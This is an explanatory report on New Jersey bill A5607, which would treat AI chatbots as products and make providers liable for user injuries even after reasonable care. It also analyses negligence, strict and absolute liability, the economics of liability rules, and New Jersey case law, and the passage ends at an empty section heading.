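# Strict product liability for AI chatbots under New Jersey bill A5607

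## What bill A5607 says and where it stands

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 is a proposed state law on chatbots, computer programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude that converse with people through messages. Three members of the General Assembly, the lower house of New Jersey's legislature, introduced it on 5 October 2026. Most of the bill concerns privacy, particularly what companies may do with records of people's conversations. Section 4 would classify chatbots as products, like cars or ladders, and make the companies that provide them liable for injuries to users even if the companies had taken all reasonable care. One Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October, and in mid-November it was awaiting action by a second.

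### How an injury suit works, and what a statute can change

A person who suffers harm and holds someone else responsible can bring a civil suit, which is usually a claim for money and never a prosecution. The injured person is the plaintiff, the person or company being sued is the defendant, and damages are the money a court orders a losing defendant to pay. The plaintiff has the burden of proof and must show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not, so the plaintiff loses if the evidence on any element is evenly balanced. In an ordinary injury suit, one element is the defendant's carelessness. A rule that removes this element makes the plaintiff's case shorter and cheaper to prove.

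Judges wrote most of that list, decision by decision, over a couple of centuries, and lawyers call the result the common law. A state legislature can change it by passing a statute that creates a claim the courts never recognised, drops an element, abolishes a defence, or fixes what a word means. Where a statute conflicts with earlier decisions, the courts follow the statute, provided it is consistent with federal law and with the state and federal constitutions. In 1987, New Jersey's legislature changed the common law on claims for harm from products by passing the Products Liability Act. But judges still decide what a statute's words mean, and they read a new statute against the older law around it. Section 4 is short, so it leaves them more to decide than a longer provision would.

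### Section 4, clause by clause

The description of Section 4 here is based on two accounts of the bill, not its full text. *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) reprinted the official statement, a summary that accompanies the bill. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek report, quoted one clause and paraphrased others. The statement covers the product classification and the duty to prevent injury but does not mention reasonable care, so that clause, the most consequential of the four, comes from Giella's paraphrase.

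The bill would classify chatbots as products in product liability actions, meaning civil claims for harm caused by a product, whatever the legal theory. AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools, as Giella notes, and the special rules on products do not cover services. Today a plaintiff would first have to persuade a judge that software which generates text is a product, and could lose on that point before the court considered the injury. The classification would settle that question in New Jersey product claims. It would not by itself make a company liable for every injury its chatbot causes, just as makers of kitchen knives are not liable for every cut.

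According to the statement that Pizarro reprints, a chatbot provider would have to ensure that using its chatbot "does not cause injury to a user". This duty concerns the result, whereas most duties in injury law concern conduct. A driver, for example, must drive carefully, and a careful driver who hits someone anyway has not broken that duty.

The clause on reasonable care fits that reading. According to Giella, a provider could be liable even if it had exercised all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot. Evidence that usually wins a negligence case for a company, such as months of testing, filters that block dangerous answers, and prompt repairs after complaints, would no longer be a complete defence. Another New Jersey bill, the GAI Accountability Act (A5090), introduced in May 2026, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent specified harmful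 conduct, but it would give a defence to companies that had made reasonable efforts. Section 4 of A5607 would deny that defence in injury claims. The main dispute about Section 4 is whether a plaintiff would still have to prove a defect, meaning something wrong with the chatbot itself. This remains unclear from the statement and Giella's report.

Under the last clause, a provider could be liable even if it did not directly distribute the chatbot to the person who was hurt. This would matter because chatbots often reach people through intermediaries. For example, a pharmacy chain's app might include a chatbot developed by another company. If the chatbot told a customer to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the customer took it and ended up in hospital, the customer could bring a product claim under Section 4. The developer could not defeat the claim just by showing that it had tested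 the chatbot thoroughly or that the customer had dealt only with the pharmacy. The pharmacy might be liable too, since Giella reports that the bill would apply to businesses that distribute chatbots or otherwise make them available, as well as to developers. The customer would still have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the injury.

Giella also reports that the bill would cover customer service, productivity and other general-purpose chatbots. That makes it broader than California's SB 243 and New York's AI Companion Models Law, which focus on companion chatbots (those designed for social or emotional relationships with users).

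### Privacy, disclosure and monthly assessments

The rest of the bill would regulate what providers do whether or not anyone gets hurt. According to the statement in Pizarro, a provider could not sell a user's chat log (the record of a conversation) or keep it for more than two years unless the law required it. The bill would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising and the use of personality profiles for anything a user had not expressly requested. A provider could use personal data from elsewhere to shape a chatbot's answers only with the user's affirmative consent, and only to carry out an express request. Users could download their chat logs at any time, and a provider could not retaliate against those who did so or who refused to let it train on their data. Each provider would also have to run a data security program, publish certain information about its chatbot on its website,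 assess the chatbot every month for risks of harm to users, and reduce those risks as the state Attorney General's rules required. Giella also reports limits on the use of children's data and a ban on presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice.

A provider that broke the bill's provisions would owe a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order the provider to stop. A user harmed by a violation of "certain provisions" could sue in the Superior Court, New Jersey's main trial court, for actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus legal fees and court costs.

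Press coverage has tended to conflate these sums with damages under Section 4, though the two serve different purposes. The $5,000 minimum exists because a privacy breach often causes little measurable loss. A Section 4 plaintiff would claim for an injury, and the damages would depend on its severity. After a death or a lasting disability, they could be in the millions. Gadget Review's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* relays a critic's warning, first reported in the ABA Journal, that the statutory damages would create outsized exposure to lawsuits. The exposure could indeed be large. If a provider unlawfully sold the chat logs of 10,000 users, and each sale counted as one violation open to private suit, the minimum damages would be $50 million. However, this objection concerns the privacy remedies and would be just as strong or weak if the bill did not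 include Section 4.

It is unclear whether the state's civil penalty applies to breaches of the Section 4 duty. The statement attaches the penalty to violations of the bill's provisions in general, while Giella describes it as a penalty for violating "specified requirements". Under the broader wording, the Attorney General might argue that a provider whose chatbot injured a user had breached the Section 4 duty and owed the state $5,000 on top of any damages to the user, though that sum would be trivial compared with the damages in a serious injury case.

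### The model bill

Section 4 of A5607 follows a model bill that three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, released on 22 January 2026 for state legislators to adapt. More than 70 organisations endorsed the approach, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), each a lawyer or policy director at one of the three groups, wrote the model bill. Their *People-First Chatbot Bill* starts from the premise that chatbots are "products, not people", and that companies should answer for them as they would for a charger that starts a fire or a faulty airbag. Both comparisons involve defective products.

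The model's liability provision is Section 7. Its first subsection imposes a duty to ensure that the use of a chatbot does not cause injury. The second makes the provider liable for injuries it caused to users through the chatbot, even if it took all reasonable care in designing and distributing it, and even if it neither distributed the chatbot directly to the user nor had a contract with the user. The third classifies chatbots as products in product liability actions. New Jersey's Section 4, as the statement and Giella describe it, closely matches these provisions. But the model is a draft for adaptation, and New Jersey's sponsors changed some of it.

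| Point | Model bill | A5607, as its statement and Giella describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent injury | Injury, without a mention of whose | Injury to a user |
| Distance from the user | Liable without direct distribution or a contract | Liable without direct distribution; no mention of contracts |
| Keeping chat logs | Up to 10 years | Up to two years |
| Minimum damages in private suits | $5,000 for each privacy violation; $5,000 in total for all disclosure violations | $5,000 for each violation of certain provisions |
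| Punitive damages (extra sums to punish the defendant) | For reckless and knowing violations | Not among the remedies in the statement |
| Public enforcement | Attorney General, district attorneys and municipalities | Attorney General |

The first row matters most for injury claims. If a chatbot encouraged a user to attack and injure a neighbour who had never used it, the model's duty would be broad enough to cover the neighbour, although its liability subsection refers only to injuries to users. New Jersey's version appears to limit the duty to users as well. However, Winters and colleagues define "user" as any natural person, regardless of age, and do not require the person to have used anything. If New Jersey kept that definition, the neighbour could argue that they count as a user.

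Two other definitions in the model determine what it covers. A chatbot is any automated system that generates text, audio, images or video in a way that simulates conversation, and a chatbot provider is any person "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available" one. Giella's account of who would fall under A5607 closely matches the second definition. A clause in Section 6 of the model preserves every existing right, claim, remedy, presumption and defence. The New Jersey statement mentions no such clause. Whether the bill includes one could matter a good deal, because such a clause would give a court a reason to keep allowing the ordinary defences to a product claim.

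The model bill exists in more than one version. The summary in Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) describes strict design requirements tied to compulsive use, suicidality, mental health harms and emotional dependence. EPIC's published version also has a section on safety by design, but it leaves each state's Attorney General to list the risks in rules, and New Jersey's monthly assessments follow that pattern.

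Other states took up the model before New Jersey did. EPIC reported that a Vermont legislator had already introduced it by the time of its release. In February 2026, Illinois Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced the liability section alone as H.B. 5044. The synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) repeats the duty and both "regardless" clauses, and it deems chatbots products "for the purpose of strict liability". The term "strict liability", the usual name for liability that does not depend on carelessness, appears in neither Section 7 of the model nor the New Jersey statement. EPIC nevertheless reads the provision as imposing strict liability. In a May update about H.B. 5044, EPIC (2026) wrote that under the bill providers can be "held strictly liable" for harms their chatbots cause. This is good evidence of what one of the drafting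 groups wanted, but a New Jersey court would give it less weight than the words New Jersey's legislature enacted.

The clearest industry objection so far also came from Illinois, where NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, testified against H.B. 5044. It argued that the bill's core error was treating AI systems as products, and that the state's fraud and negligence laws already dealt with bad actors without punishing responsible developers. The same objection could be raised against Section 4 of A5607, although NetChoice was addressing Illinois legislators.

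### The vote in Trenton and the steps that remain

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor A5607, and Anthony Angelozzi co-sponsors it. Danielsen chairs the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee, which heard the bill in Trenton on 19 October and approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention. Antwan McClellan, a Republican, voted against it. Paul Kanitra, also a Republican, abstained after complaining, in Pizarro's account, of "cavemen" who had not discovered fire and were now trying to stomp it out. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted yes but admitted to "certain reservations".

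Danielsen told the committee that the bill would make a chatbot "a product under the liability framework" and have providers "taking care not to cause injury". The second phrase describes a negligence rule, but Section 4 would make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. An offhand remark at a hearing will not decide what the bill means, but it suggests that the members who voted for it may not all have had the same rule in mind.

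The witnesses whose testimony the press reported supported the bill. Beverly Brown Ruggia, who spoke for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, called it "the right approach" and argued that the state could not rely on promises from technology executives. Kara Williams of EPIC, who wrote the model bill with two others, praised its "robust liability framework", as EPIC reported the next day. EPIC's written testimony, which Giella quotes, listed the harms that concerned it: suicide and self-harm, violence against others, sexual exploitation, financial scams, damage to reputation, and psychological harms such as depression and unhealthy emotional attachment. Tort law treats these harms very differently. EPIC argues for strong liability because many of the major companies "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits", a line that Reclaim the Net's *New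 Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* quotes. That explains why EPIC wants companies to face lawsuits, but it is a weaker reason for holding liable a company that did put safety first, which is the case the reasonable-care clause addresses.

The hearing left some questions open, including the bill's geographic scope, which Pizarro describes as unclear. A state law on an online service has to specify, for instance, whether it protects New Jersey residents wherever they are or anyone who is in the state.

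Ross Barnes, the founder of a British AI consulting firm, told Giella that treating chatbots as consumer products was the right instinct and that companies would build to the strictest state's standard "rather than run fifty versions". He also warned against rules that freeze today's technology. Giella cites a 2025 Rutgers University study in which 57 percent of New Jersey residents had used ChatGPT at least once and 59 percent favoured strict regulation of AI. The second figure measures support for regulation in general, and people who want strict rules might still oppose holding a careful company liable.

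After the vote, the bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which handles measures that affect state spending. The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* described the same referral in November, and Giella reported on 17 November that the bill was still in that committee. The committee can approve the bill, amend it or take no action. If approved, the bill would go to the full Assembly, then the Senate, and then Governor Mikie Sherrill, who would sign or veto it. Giella's account of these steps does not mention an effective date or a companion bill in the Senate, which would let both houses work on the proposal at once. Lawmakers could also change the wording of Section 4 at any of the remaining votes.

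## Negligence, strict liability and absolute liability

If Section 4 removed the defence of reasonable care, what a plaintiff had to prove would depend on the liability rule that replaced negligence. Negligence, strict liability and absolute liability all require the plaintiff to show an injury and a causal link to the defendant, but they differ in what else the plaintiff has to show.

### What a plaintiff must prove

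Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell short of it, and that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability applies even if the defendant was careful, but for products it normally requires a defect, meaning something that makes the product not reasonably fit, suitable or safe. Under absolute liability, the plaintiff only has to prove that the product caused the injury, not that the defendant was careless or that the product was defective.

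Suppose a chatbot advises a user to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, and the fumes damage the user's lungs. To win in negligence, the user would have to show that a reasonable company would have caught this kind of answer, perhaps through testing, and that this would have prevented the injury. The claim would fail if the best filter a reasonable company would have used would also have missed the answer. In strict liability, the user would not have to prove that the company was careless, but would have to show that the chatbot was defective, for instance because a safer design was practical. Under absolute liability, the user would only have to show that the answer led them to mix the chemicals and that the fumes caused the injury.

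| | Negligence | Strict liability for products | Absolute liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Must prove | Must prove | Must prove |
| Carelessness | Must prove | Need not prove | Need not prove |
| Defect | Need not prove | Must prove | Need not prove |
| Cause of the injury | The carelessness | The defect | The product |

People often say "strict liability" when they mean absolute liability. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call the word "strict" misleading if it suggests that a seller is liable merely because its product hurt someone. The product must also be substandard in some way, and they argue that every kind of defect implies some fault by the manufacturer. NetChoice's testimony against the Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, conflates the two rules, describing the bill first as strict product liability and then as "absolute responsibility for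 uncontrollable harms". Section 4 of A5607 could be read as imposing either strict or absolute liability.

Outside product cases, American courts impose liability without fault on only a few activities, such as keeping wild animals. According to Shavell (2018), the activity must be uncommon and must be highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. He considers the requirement that it be uncommon a logical error. While courts apply that requirement, operating a chatbot with millions of users is unlikely to qualify, so a plaintiff who wants to avoid proving negligence has to rely on product law or a new statute.

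### The Hand formula and a worked example

Negligence law needs some way to decide how much care is reasonable. In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, proposed a formula in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. The law requires a precaution when its cost, B (for "burden"), is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

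B < P × L

If a $100 precaution would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $1,000, so a company that skips the precaution is negligent. When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. Juries rarely see the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula describes the trade-off behind that instruction.

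Without safeguards, a hypothetical chatbot with 10 million users causes five injuries a year at $4 million each, a total loss of $20 million. Safeguard A costs $6 million a year and Safeguard B costs $15 million. Each prevents a different two of the injuries, saving $8 million a year, so reasonable care requires only Safeguard A. Nothing can prevent the fifth injury.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost of safeguards | Injuries left | Damages owed in negligence | Damages owed under absolute liability | Provider's total cost: negligence / absolute |
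|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5 | $8 million | $20 million | $8 million / $20 million |
| A only | $6 million | 3 | $0 | $12 million | $6 million / $18 million |
| A and B | $21 million | 1 | $0 | $4 million | $21 million / $25 million |

If a provider installs only safeguard A, three people are still injured each year. The provider owes them nothing in negligence, because it has taken every precaution worth its cost. (With no safeguards, it would owe $8 million for the two injuries that safeguard A would have prevented.) Under absolute liability it owes $12 million, or $1.20 per user. Safeguard B would cost $15 million and avoid $8 million in damages, so safeguard A alone is still the cheapest choice, as it is under negligence.

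Strict liability with a defect requirement would probably give the same result as negligence in this example. If the three remaining injuries come from the chatbot's design, and the only safer design costs more than it saves, a court that weighs risks against costs has little basis for finding a defect. Goldberg and Zipursky point to a large literature arguing that defect and fault are much the same for designs and warnings. The step from strict to absolute liability could therefore matter far more to a chatbot provider than the step from negligence to strict liability.

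### Who pays, and how much people use the product

The economist Steven Shavell explained why a change of rule can move so much money while leaving the level of care where it was. As Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, a seller facing a negligence rule takes due care to avoid liability, and a seller who must pay for every accident takes the same care because it is cheaper than paying damages. What changes is who bears the remaining losses and how much of the activity takes place. (Shavell calls the second rule strict liability, but his basic version has no defect requirement, so it is absolute liability in the terms used here.)

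The liability rule affects activity through the price. Let c be the cost of serving one customer, including safeguards, and l the expected injury loss per customer. In a competitive market, the price is c under negligence and c + l under absolute liability. Suppose the invented chatbot costs $10 per user per year to run before safeguards, Safeguard A adds $0.60, and l is $1.20. Then c is $10.60, and an annual subscription would cost $10.60 under negligence and $11.80 under absolute liability.

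A user who thinks the chatbot is harmless and values it at $11 a year will subscribe at $10.60, a price that excludes injury losses. Her use costs $11.80 once injuries are counted, so society loses $0.80. She would not subscribe if the price included those losses and was $11.80. If she had known the risk, she would have added the $1.20 to the lower price herself and not subscribed under either rule. Shavell concludes that the choice of rule does not matter when customers know the risks perfectly, but does matter when they misjudge them, because a price that includes injury losses corrects for their mistake.

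This result is weaker for chatbots than for the restaurant meals in Shavell's example. It holds only for losses that money can fully compensate. A customer who underestimates a risk of death will accept more of it than she would if she knew the true risk, whatever a court later awards her family. Some of the harms behind the chatbot bills are suicides. A price also affects whether people buy a product more than how heavily they use it. In another of Shavell's examples, someone who owns a power mower has no reason to mow less often if the manufacturer pays for every accident. A flat monthly subscription likewise gives people no reason to use a chatbot less. Many people use chatbots for free, so there is no price to raise. A provider facing an extra cost of $1.20 per user might instead show more advertising, limit messages, or stop answering questions on risky subjects.

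The liability rule may well affect one kind of care, research into better safeguards. Courts can judge whether a company used existing precautions, but they are less able to judge whether it looked hard enough for new ones. Shavell notes that if the standard of due care leaves out safety research, firms will do too little of it under negligence. Suppose research could cut the cost of safeguard B from $15 million to $7 million a year. Under absolute liability, the provider would then install it and save $1 million a year. Under negligence, the discovery would cost the provider $7 million a year, because reasonable care requires a precaution that costs $7 million and saves $8 million. Competitors might make the discovery anyway, and a court might penalise a company that deliberately avoided looking. Still, in a field where most of the useful safeguards may not exist yet, the effect on research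 seems a better argument for liability without fault than the hope that companies will install more of the safeguards they already have.

### How New Jersey reached strict liability

New Jersey's courts adopted strict liability in response to injured buyers who could not win under the existing rules, rather than on the basis of economic models. According to the state judiciary's history, New Jersey Courts' *Products Liability* (2020), consumers in the 1950s found it difficult to prove negligence against distant manufacturers with elaborate production processes, and they could not prove it against shops that merely stocked the goods. A warranty (a seller's promise about the quality of goods) protected only the actual buyer, and manufacturers wrote their warranties narrowly.

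This changed after a Keansburg woman's new Plymouth suddenly veered into a brick wall, as Feinman and Edwards (2024) recount in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc. (1960)*. The car was too badly damaged for anyone to identify the part that had failed. Her husband had bought it from a dealer, and the printed warranty promised little more than replacement parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. Chrysler, the manufacturer, argued that it had no contract with the couple because it had sold the car to the dealer. In 1960 the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that a new car carries an implied warranty of reasonable suitability. The court held that the manufacturer owes this warranty to the final buyer and, according to New Jersey Courts, to family members and others who use the car with the buyer's consent. It reasoned that ordinary buyers cannot inspect a car's mechanics, and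 that the losses should fall on those who can control the danger or spread its cost.

Five years later the court dropped the language of warranty in a case about a carpet. Mr. Santor had bought nationally advertised carpeting that developed strange lines soon after it was laid. The shop closed, and he eventually traced the dealer to Maine. In *Santor v. A & M Karagheusian, Inc*, Francis (1965) wrote for the court that Santor could sue the manufacturer directly, and that "strict liability in tort" described the manufacturer's obligation better than an implied contract did. (A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract.) The purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of defective products, since the people harmed "ordinarily are powerless to protect themselves". Francis called this "enterprise liability". But liability in both cases depended on a defect, which the carpet manufacturer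 had admitted at trial.

The court extended strict liability furthest in 1982, in an asbestos case called *Beshada*. It held manufacturers liable for failing to warn of dangers that, on the assumed facts, nobody could have known about at the time of sale, reasoning that "culpability is irrelevant" in strict liability. According to New Jersey Courts, many people thought this went too far, and within two years the court had limited the decision. The Products Liability Act of 1987 kept strict liability for defective products, but courts have read the Act as meant to stop that liability from expanding. This history gives some support to both sides of the debate over Section 4. New Jersey dropped the requirement to prove carelessness because consumers could not meet it, but it pulled back when liability reached dangers that manufacturers could not have discovered.

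### The case for liability without fault

The reasons the court gave in *Henningsen* and *Santor* remain the main arguments for making chatbot providers pay without proof of carelessness. The simplest is that doing so spreads losses. In the invented example, under negligence, three people a year bear losses of $4 million each, which would ruin most households. Absolute liability would divide the same $12 million among 10 million users, at $1.20 each. Most people would agree to pay that if they did not know whether they would be among the three.

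Providers also know much more about the risk than users do. A user sees only their own conversations, while a provider can look for patterns across millions of conversations, its test results and the complaints it receives. The provider is therefore more likely to notice, for example, that a chatbot gives dangerous answers late in long conversations. Making the provider bear the losses gives it a reason to look for such problems.

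The difficulty of proving carelessness also affects how much care a company takes, which the worked example left out. Shavell assumed that courts can easily tell whether a defendant took due care. In practice, a plaintiff would need the provider's internal records and experts to interpret them. Safeguard A costs $6 million and prevents injuries worth $8 million, so a provider has a financial reason to install it only if it would otherwise expect to pay at least three-quarters of those losses. If half of the victims gave up or lost because they could not prove carelessness, the provider would expect to pay $4 million without the safeguard, which is less than the cost of installing it. Absolute liability would restore the incentive to the extent that it let more victims win. But victims would still have to prove causation, which may be harder than proving carelessness in many chatbot cases.

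### Objections from industry and from economists

NetChoice mainly objects that chatbots are too unpredictable for this kind of liability. It argues that a faulty brake pad fails in a foreseeable way and stays the same after it leaves the factory, while a chatbot changes with each update and its output depends on what the user types. NetChoice adds that the same answer can help one person and hurt another, so no company can predict every failure before release.

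That is true of individual answers, but liability does not require a company to predict individual injuries. A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn, only roughly how many. A provider that expects about three injuries a year can set aside $12 million without knowing who will be hurt. The objection is stronger for a newly released model, which has no injury record to base an estimate on, and for faults that could affect many users at once. Even then, the provider can predict the harm better than users can, so unpredictability alone does not explain why users should bear the loss. It is a better argument for keeping a defect requirement, since a chatbot may give some harmful answers without being defective.

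A second objection concerns lost benefits. NetChoice warns that companies will avoid developing AI applications altogether rather than face unlimited liability. The total would have no fixed ceiling, but "unlimited" overstates it because a provider would owe damages only for injuries its chatbot caused. The objection still has force, because a provider would pay for each of those injuries and collect little or nothing for the injuries its chatbot prevented. If a chatbot's medical answers sent a thousand people to hospital in time and harmed two, the provider would pay for the two, and its cheapest response might be to stop answering medical questions. It could recover some of the value of those answers only by charging for them.

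Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give examples of this kind of loss. After lawsuits over the DPT vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus, its price rose about twentyfold and over a million fewer preschool children were vaccinated, but the vaccine became no safer. Small-aircraft manufacturers' spending on liability and legal defence rose about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, but researchers could not link this to any fall in fatal accidents. The manufacturers blamed liability costs for a drop in their sales from 17,811 planes in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later.

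Polinsky and Shavell also include the cost of lawsuits, which Shavell's 1980 model had set at zero. They estimate that delivering one dollar to a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. At that rate, getting $12 million to the victims in the worked example would cost about $24 million in total. They add that many victims already have insurance that covers part of their losses, and that bad publicity gives companies a reason to avoid harm even without lawsuits. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982.

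Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion that product liability is often not worth its cost applies where market pressure and regulation are already strong, as they are for cars and medicines. Chatbots only partly meet those conditions. They are widely used and the press covers them closely, but Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure is weak when harms are rare or hard to trace to a product. A suicide to which a private chatbot conversation contributed may be both. Regulation is weaker still, and EPIC's written testimony for A5607, quoted by Giella, describes chatbots as "almost entirely unregulated". If the bill's monthly risk assessments worked as intended, though, they would weaken the case for its liability provision.

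Polinsky and Shavell's figures on prices weigh less heavily against liability than their conclusion does. They calculate that, given typical legal costs, including injury losses in the price distorts purchases more than it corrects them unless customers underestimate the risk by more than half or overestimate it by more than double. In the worked example, users underestimate the risk by that much if they put it at less than $0.60 a year, and many probably put it at zero. The lawsuits would still have a direct cost, of uncertain size. Absolute liability would make each case cheaper to decide because the parties would no longer argue over carelessness, but it would also encourage more people to sue. Shavell mentioned both effects in 1980 without saying which would be larger.

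Goldberg and Zipursky, replying to Polinsky and Shavell, call the pair's evidence "surprisingly scant" and doubt that any body of law could meet the standard the pair set. They add that Polinsky and Shavell's argument would eliminate negligence claims against manufacturers of widely sold products, as well as strict liability. The argument therefore fits poorly with NetChoice's position that Illinois should rely on negligence and fraud law. Goldberg and Zipursky's reply also offers little support for absolute liability, because it defends product liability law on the principle that a person "wrongfully injured" by a dangerous product should be able to hold its manufacturer to account. If a provider took all reasonable care and its chatbot had no defect, it is hard to say what the wrong was. The argument for making the provider pay would have to rest on spreading losses and on incentives for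 research.

NetChoice would fill any specific gaps in negligence law with targeted amendments. Whether that would be enough depends mostly on how often injured users with good claims lose because they lack proof. That was the problem in *Henningsen*, and it could easily recur when the evidence is on a provider's servers. A legislature could respond by requiring the provider to prove that it was careful, which would still let a careful provider avoid liability.

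### Bill A5090 and the reasonable-efforts defence

The other New Jersey chatbot bill, A5090, takes roughly that approach, but only for penalties owed to the state. The New Jersey Legislature's *GAI Accountability Act* (2026) would apply when a generative AI platform does something that would be murder, assault, theft by deception, extortion or one of certain offences against children if a human did it. It would also apply when a platform gives a user information that helps them commit one of those crimes, unless similar information is publicly available elsewhere. The Attorney General would have to prove the violation, but reasonable efforts to prevent it would be an affirmative defence, which the defendant normally has to prove. The company would therefore have to produce and explain its own testing records, which removes much of the difficulty that injured users face in negligence claims.

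The provider in the worked example, with safeguard A installed, would have a good defence under A5090 but would owe $12 million under A5607 if courts read Section 4 as absolute liability. The bills also differ in who could sue and who would receive the money. Only the Attorney General could enforce A5090, so an injured user would need a separate claim to recover anything.

A penalty of $20,000 per violation might not change a large provider's behaviour. If each of the five injuries in the example counted as one violation, a provider with no safeguards would owe the state $100,000 a year, far less than the $6 million cost of safeguard A. The penalties would equal that cost only at 300 violations a year. There could be that many, since a violation under A5090 does not always require an injury, but the penalties would change the provider's behaviour only if it expected the Attorney General to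 find and prove most of them.

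## Whether a chatbot is a product under New Jersey law

The Products Liability Act covers only products, so a company sued under it today would probably argue first that its chatbot is not one. If the judge agreed, the user who inhaled fumes from bleach and ammonia would have only a negligence claim.

A plaintiff who establishes that a chatbot is a product, however, generally loses the separate negligence claim, because the Act governs any claim for harm caused by a product, "irrespective of the theory underlying the claim", except claims for breach of an express warranty. Lawyers who cannot predict how a judge will rule plead both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), addressed to a San Francisco court, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both theories. A New Jersey plaintiff could do the same, but only one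 of the two sets of claims would normally survive the judge's ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

The Act does not define "product", so judges have to find a definition elsewhere. Two federal courts did so in a case about software that scored criminal defendants.

### Rodgers v. Christie

*June Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, which the federal trial court in New Jersey decided in June 2019, arose from a murder. In January 2017, New Jersey had largely replaced money bail with a system in which judges base pretrial release on the risk a defendant poses. To help them, the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm the Arnold Foundation developed. It uses nine factors from court records to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Judges must consider the scores but may reject the resulting recommendation.

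According to the complaint, state police arrested Jules Black on 5 April 2017 for possessing a gun as a convicted felon, and he went free the next day because his score was low. Three days later he allegedly murdered 26-year-old Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation under the Products Liability Act, arguing that the assessment was defective because it left out risk indicators for gun possession and sex crimes.

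Judge Joseph Rodriguez took his definition of a product from section 19 of the Third Restatement of Torts. A Restatement is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Restatements are not binding, but New Jersey courts often consult this one in product cases. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", meaning physical goods such as cars and ladders. It also includes other items, such as electricity and real property (land and buildings), if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of physical goods. It excludes services, even those a business charges for.

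Rodriguez held that the assessment met no part of this definition. It was not a physical thing, the foundation did not distribute it commercially, and it was not one of the "other items". He described it as "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" for judges and added that the First Amendment ruled out liability for such material. He also found no plausible case that the score was the proximate cause of the murder, because a judge had decided to release Black.

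The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020). Judge Krause reasoned that the foundation did not distribute the assessment commercially, a finding Rodgers did not contest on appeal, and that a formula for estimating risk was neither tangible property nor "remotely" analogous to it. Rodgers argued that the assessment was unfit for its purpose, but Krause replied that the Act requires a defective product, and that doing harm or working badly does not make something a product.

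This decision is weaker authority than it looks. The court marked the opinion as non-precedential, so it does not bind even later panels of the same court. New Jersey's Supreme Court had not answered the question, and a federal court applying state law can only predict how that court would rule. Both sides accepted section 19's definition, and the court assumed that it applied without hearing argument about it. Rodgers's lawyers then barely engaged with the definition. A New Jersey judge with a better-argued case about a chatbot could consider the question afresh, and Krause left some room for that by noting that the Third Restatement allows at least some intangible items to be products.

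### How far a chatbot differs from a risk score

A chatbot company would probably not succeed in arguing that its chatbot is not distributed commercially. Companies offer chatbots to the general public and charge many users a monthly fee, and 74 percent of New Jersey residents had used AI tools, according to the Rutgers study that Giella cites. Free versions are only a slightly harder case, because Section 20 of the same Restatement treats a business as a distributor when it provides products to promote their use or some other commercial activity, and free chatbots attract subscribers and advertising.

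A judge received the foundation's scores and had to weigh them against everything else in the file, whereas a chatbot's answer goes straight to a user who may be alone and unable to check it. In this respect a chatbot is more like ordinary consumer goods than the assessment was, although the lack of an expert intermediary matters more to causation than to whether something is a product.

The main obstacle to treating a chatbot as a product is its content. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain needs a doctor receives guidance or a recommendation, which both courts placed outside the Act. A plaintiff could reply that the assessment was little more than a scoring sheet, while a chatbot is a large piece of software with an interface, filters, settings and often a memory of earlier conversations. Any of those parts can be faulty regardless of the ideas the chatbot expresses. The Restatement's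 notes on software suggest an analogy with sales law, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. ChatGPT would count as goods under that distinction, even though it writes a different answer for each customer.

Comparing chatbots to electricity also helps plaintiffs. A company generates electricity centrally, delivers it over a network and bills for it monthly, yet it can still be a product under section 19. But electricity injures people directly, by shock or fire, whereas a chatbot's words do harm only through someone who reads or hears them. The courts in *Rodgers* were reluctant to extend product law to that kind of harm.

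### Rented trucks, dentists and beauty parlours

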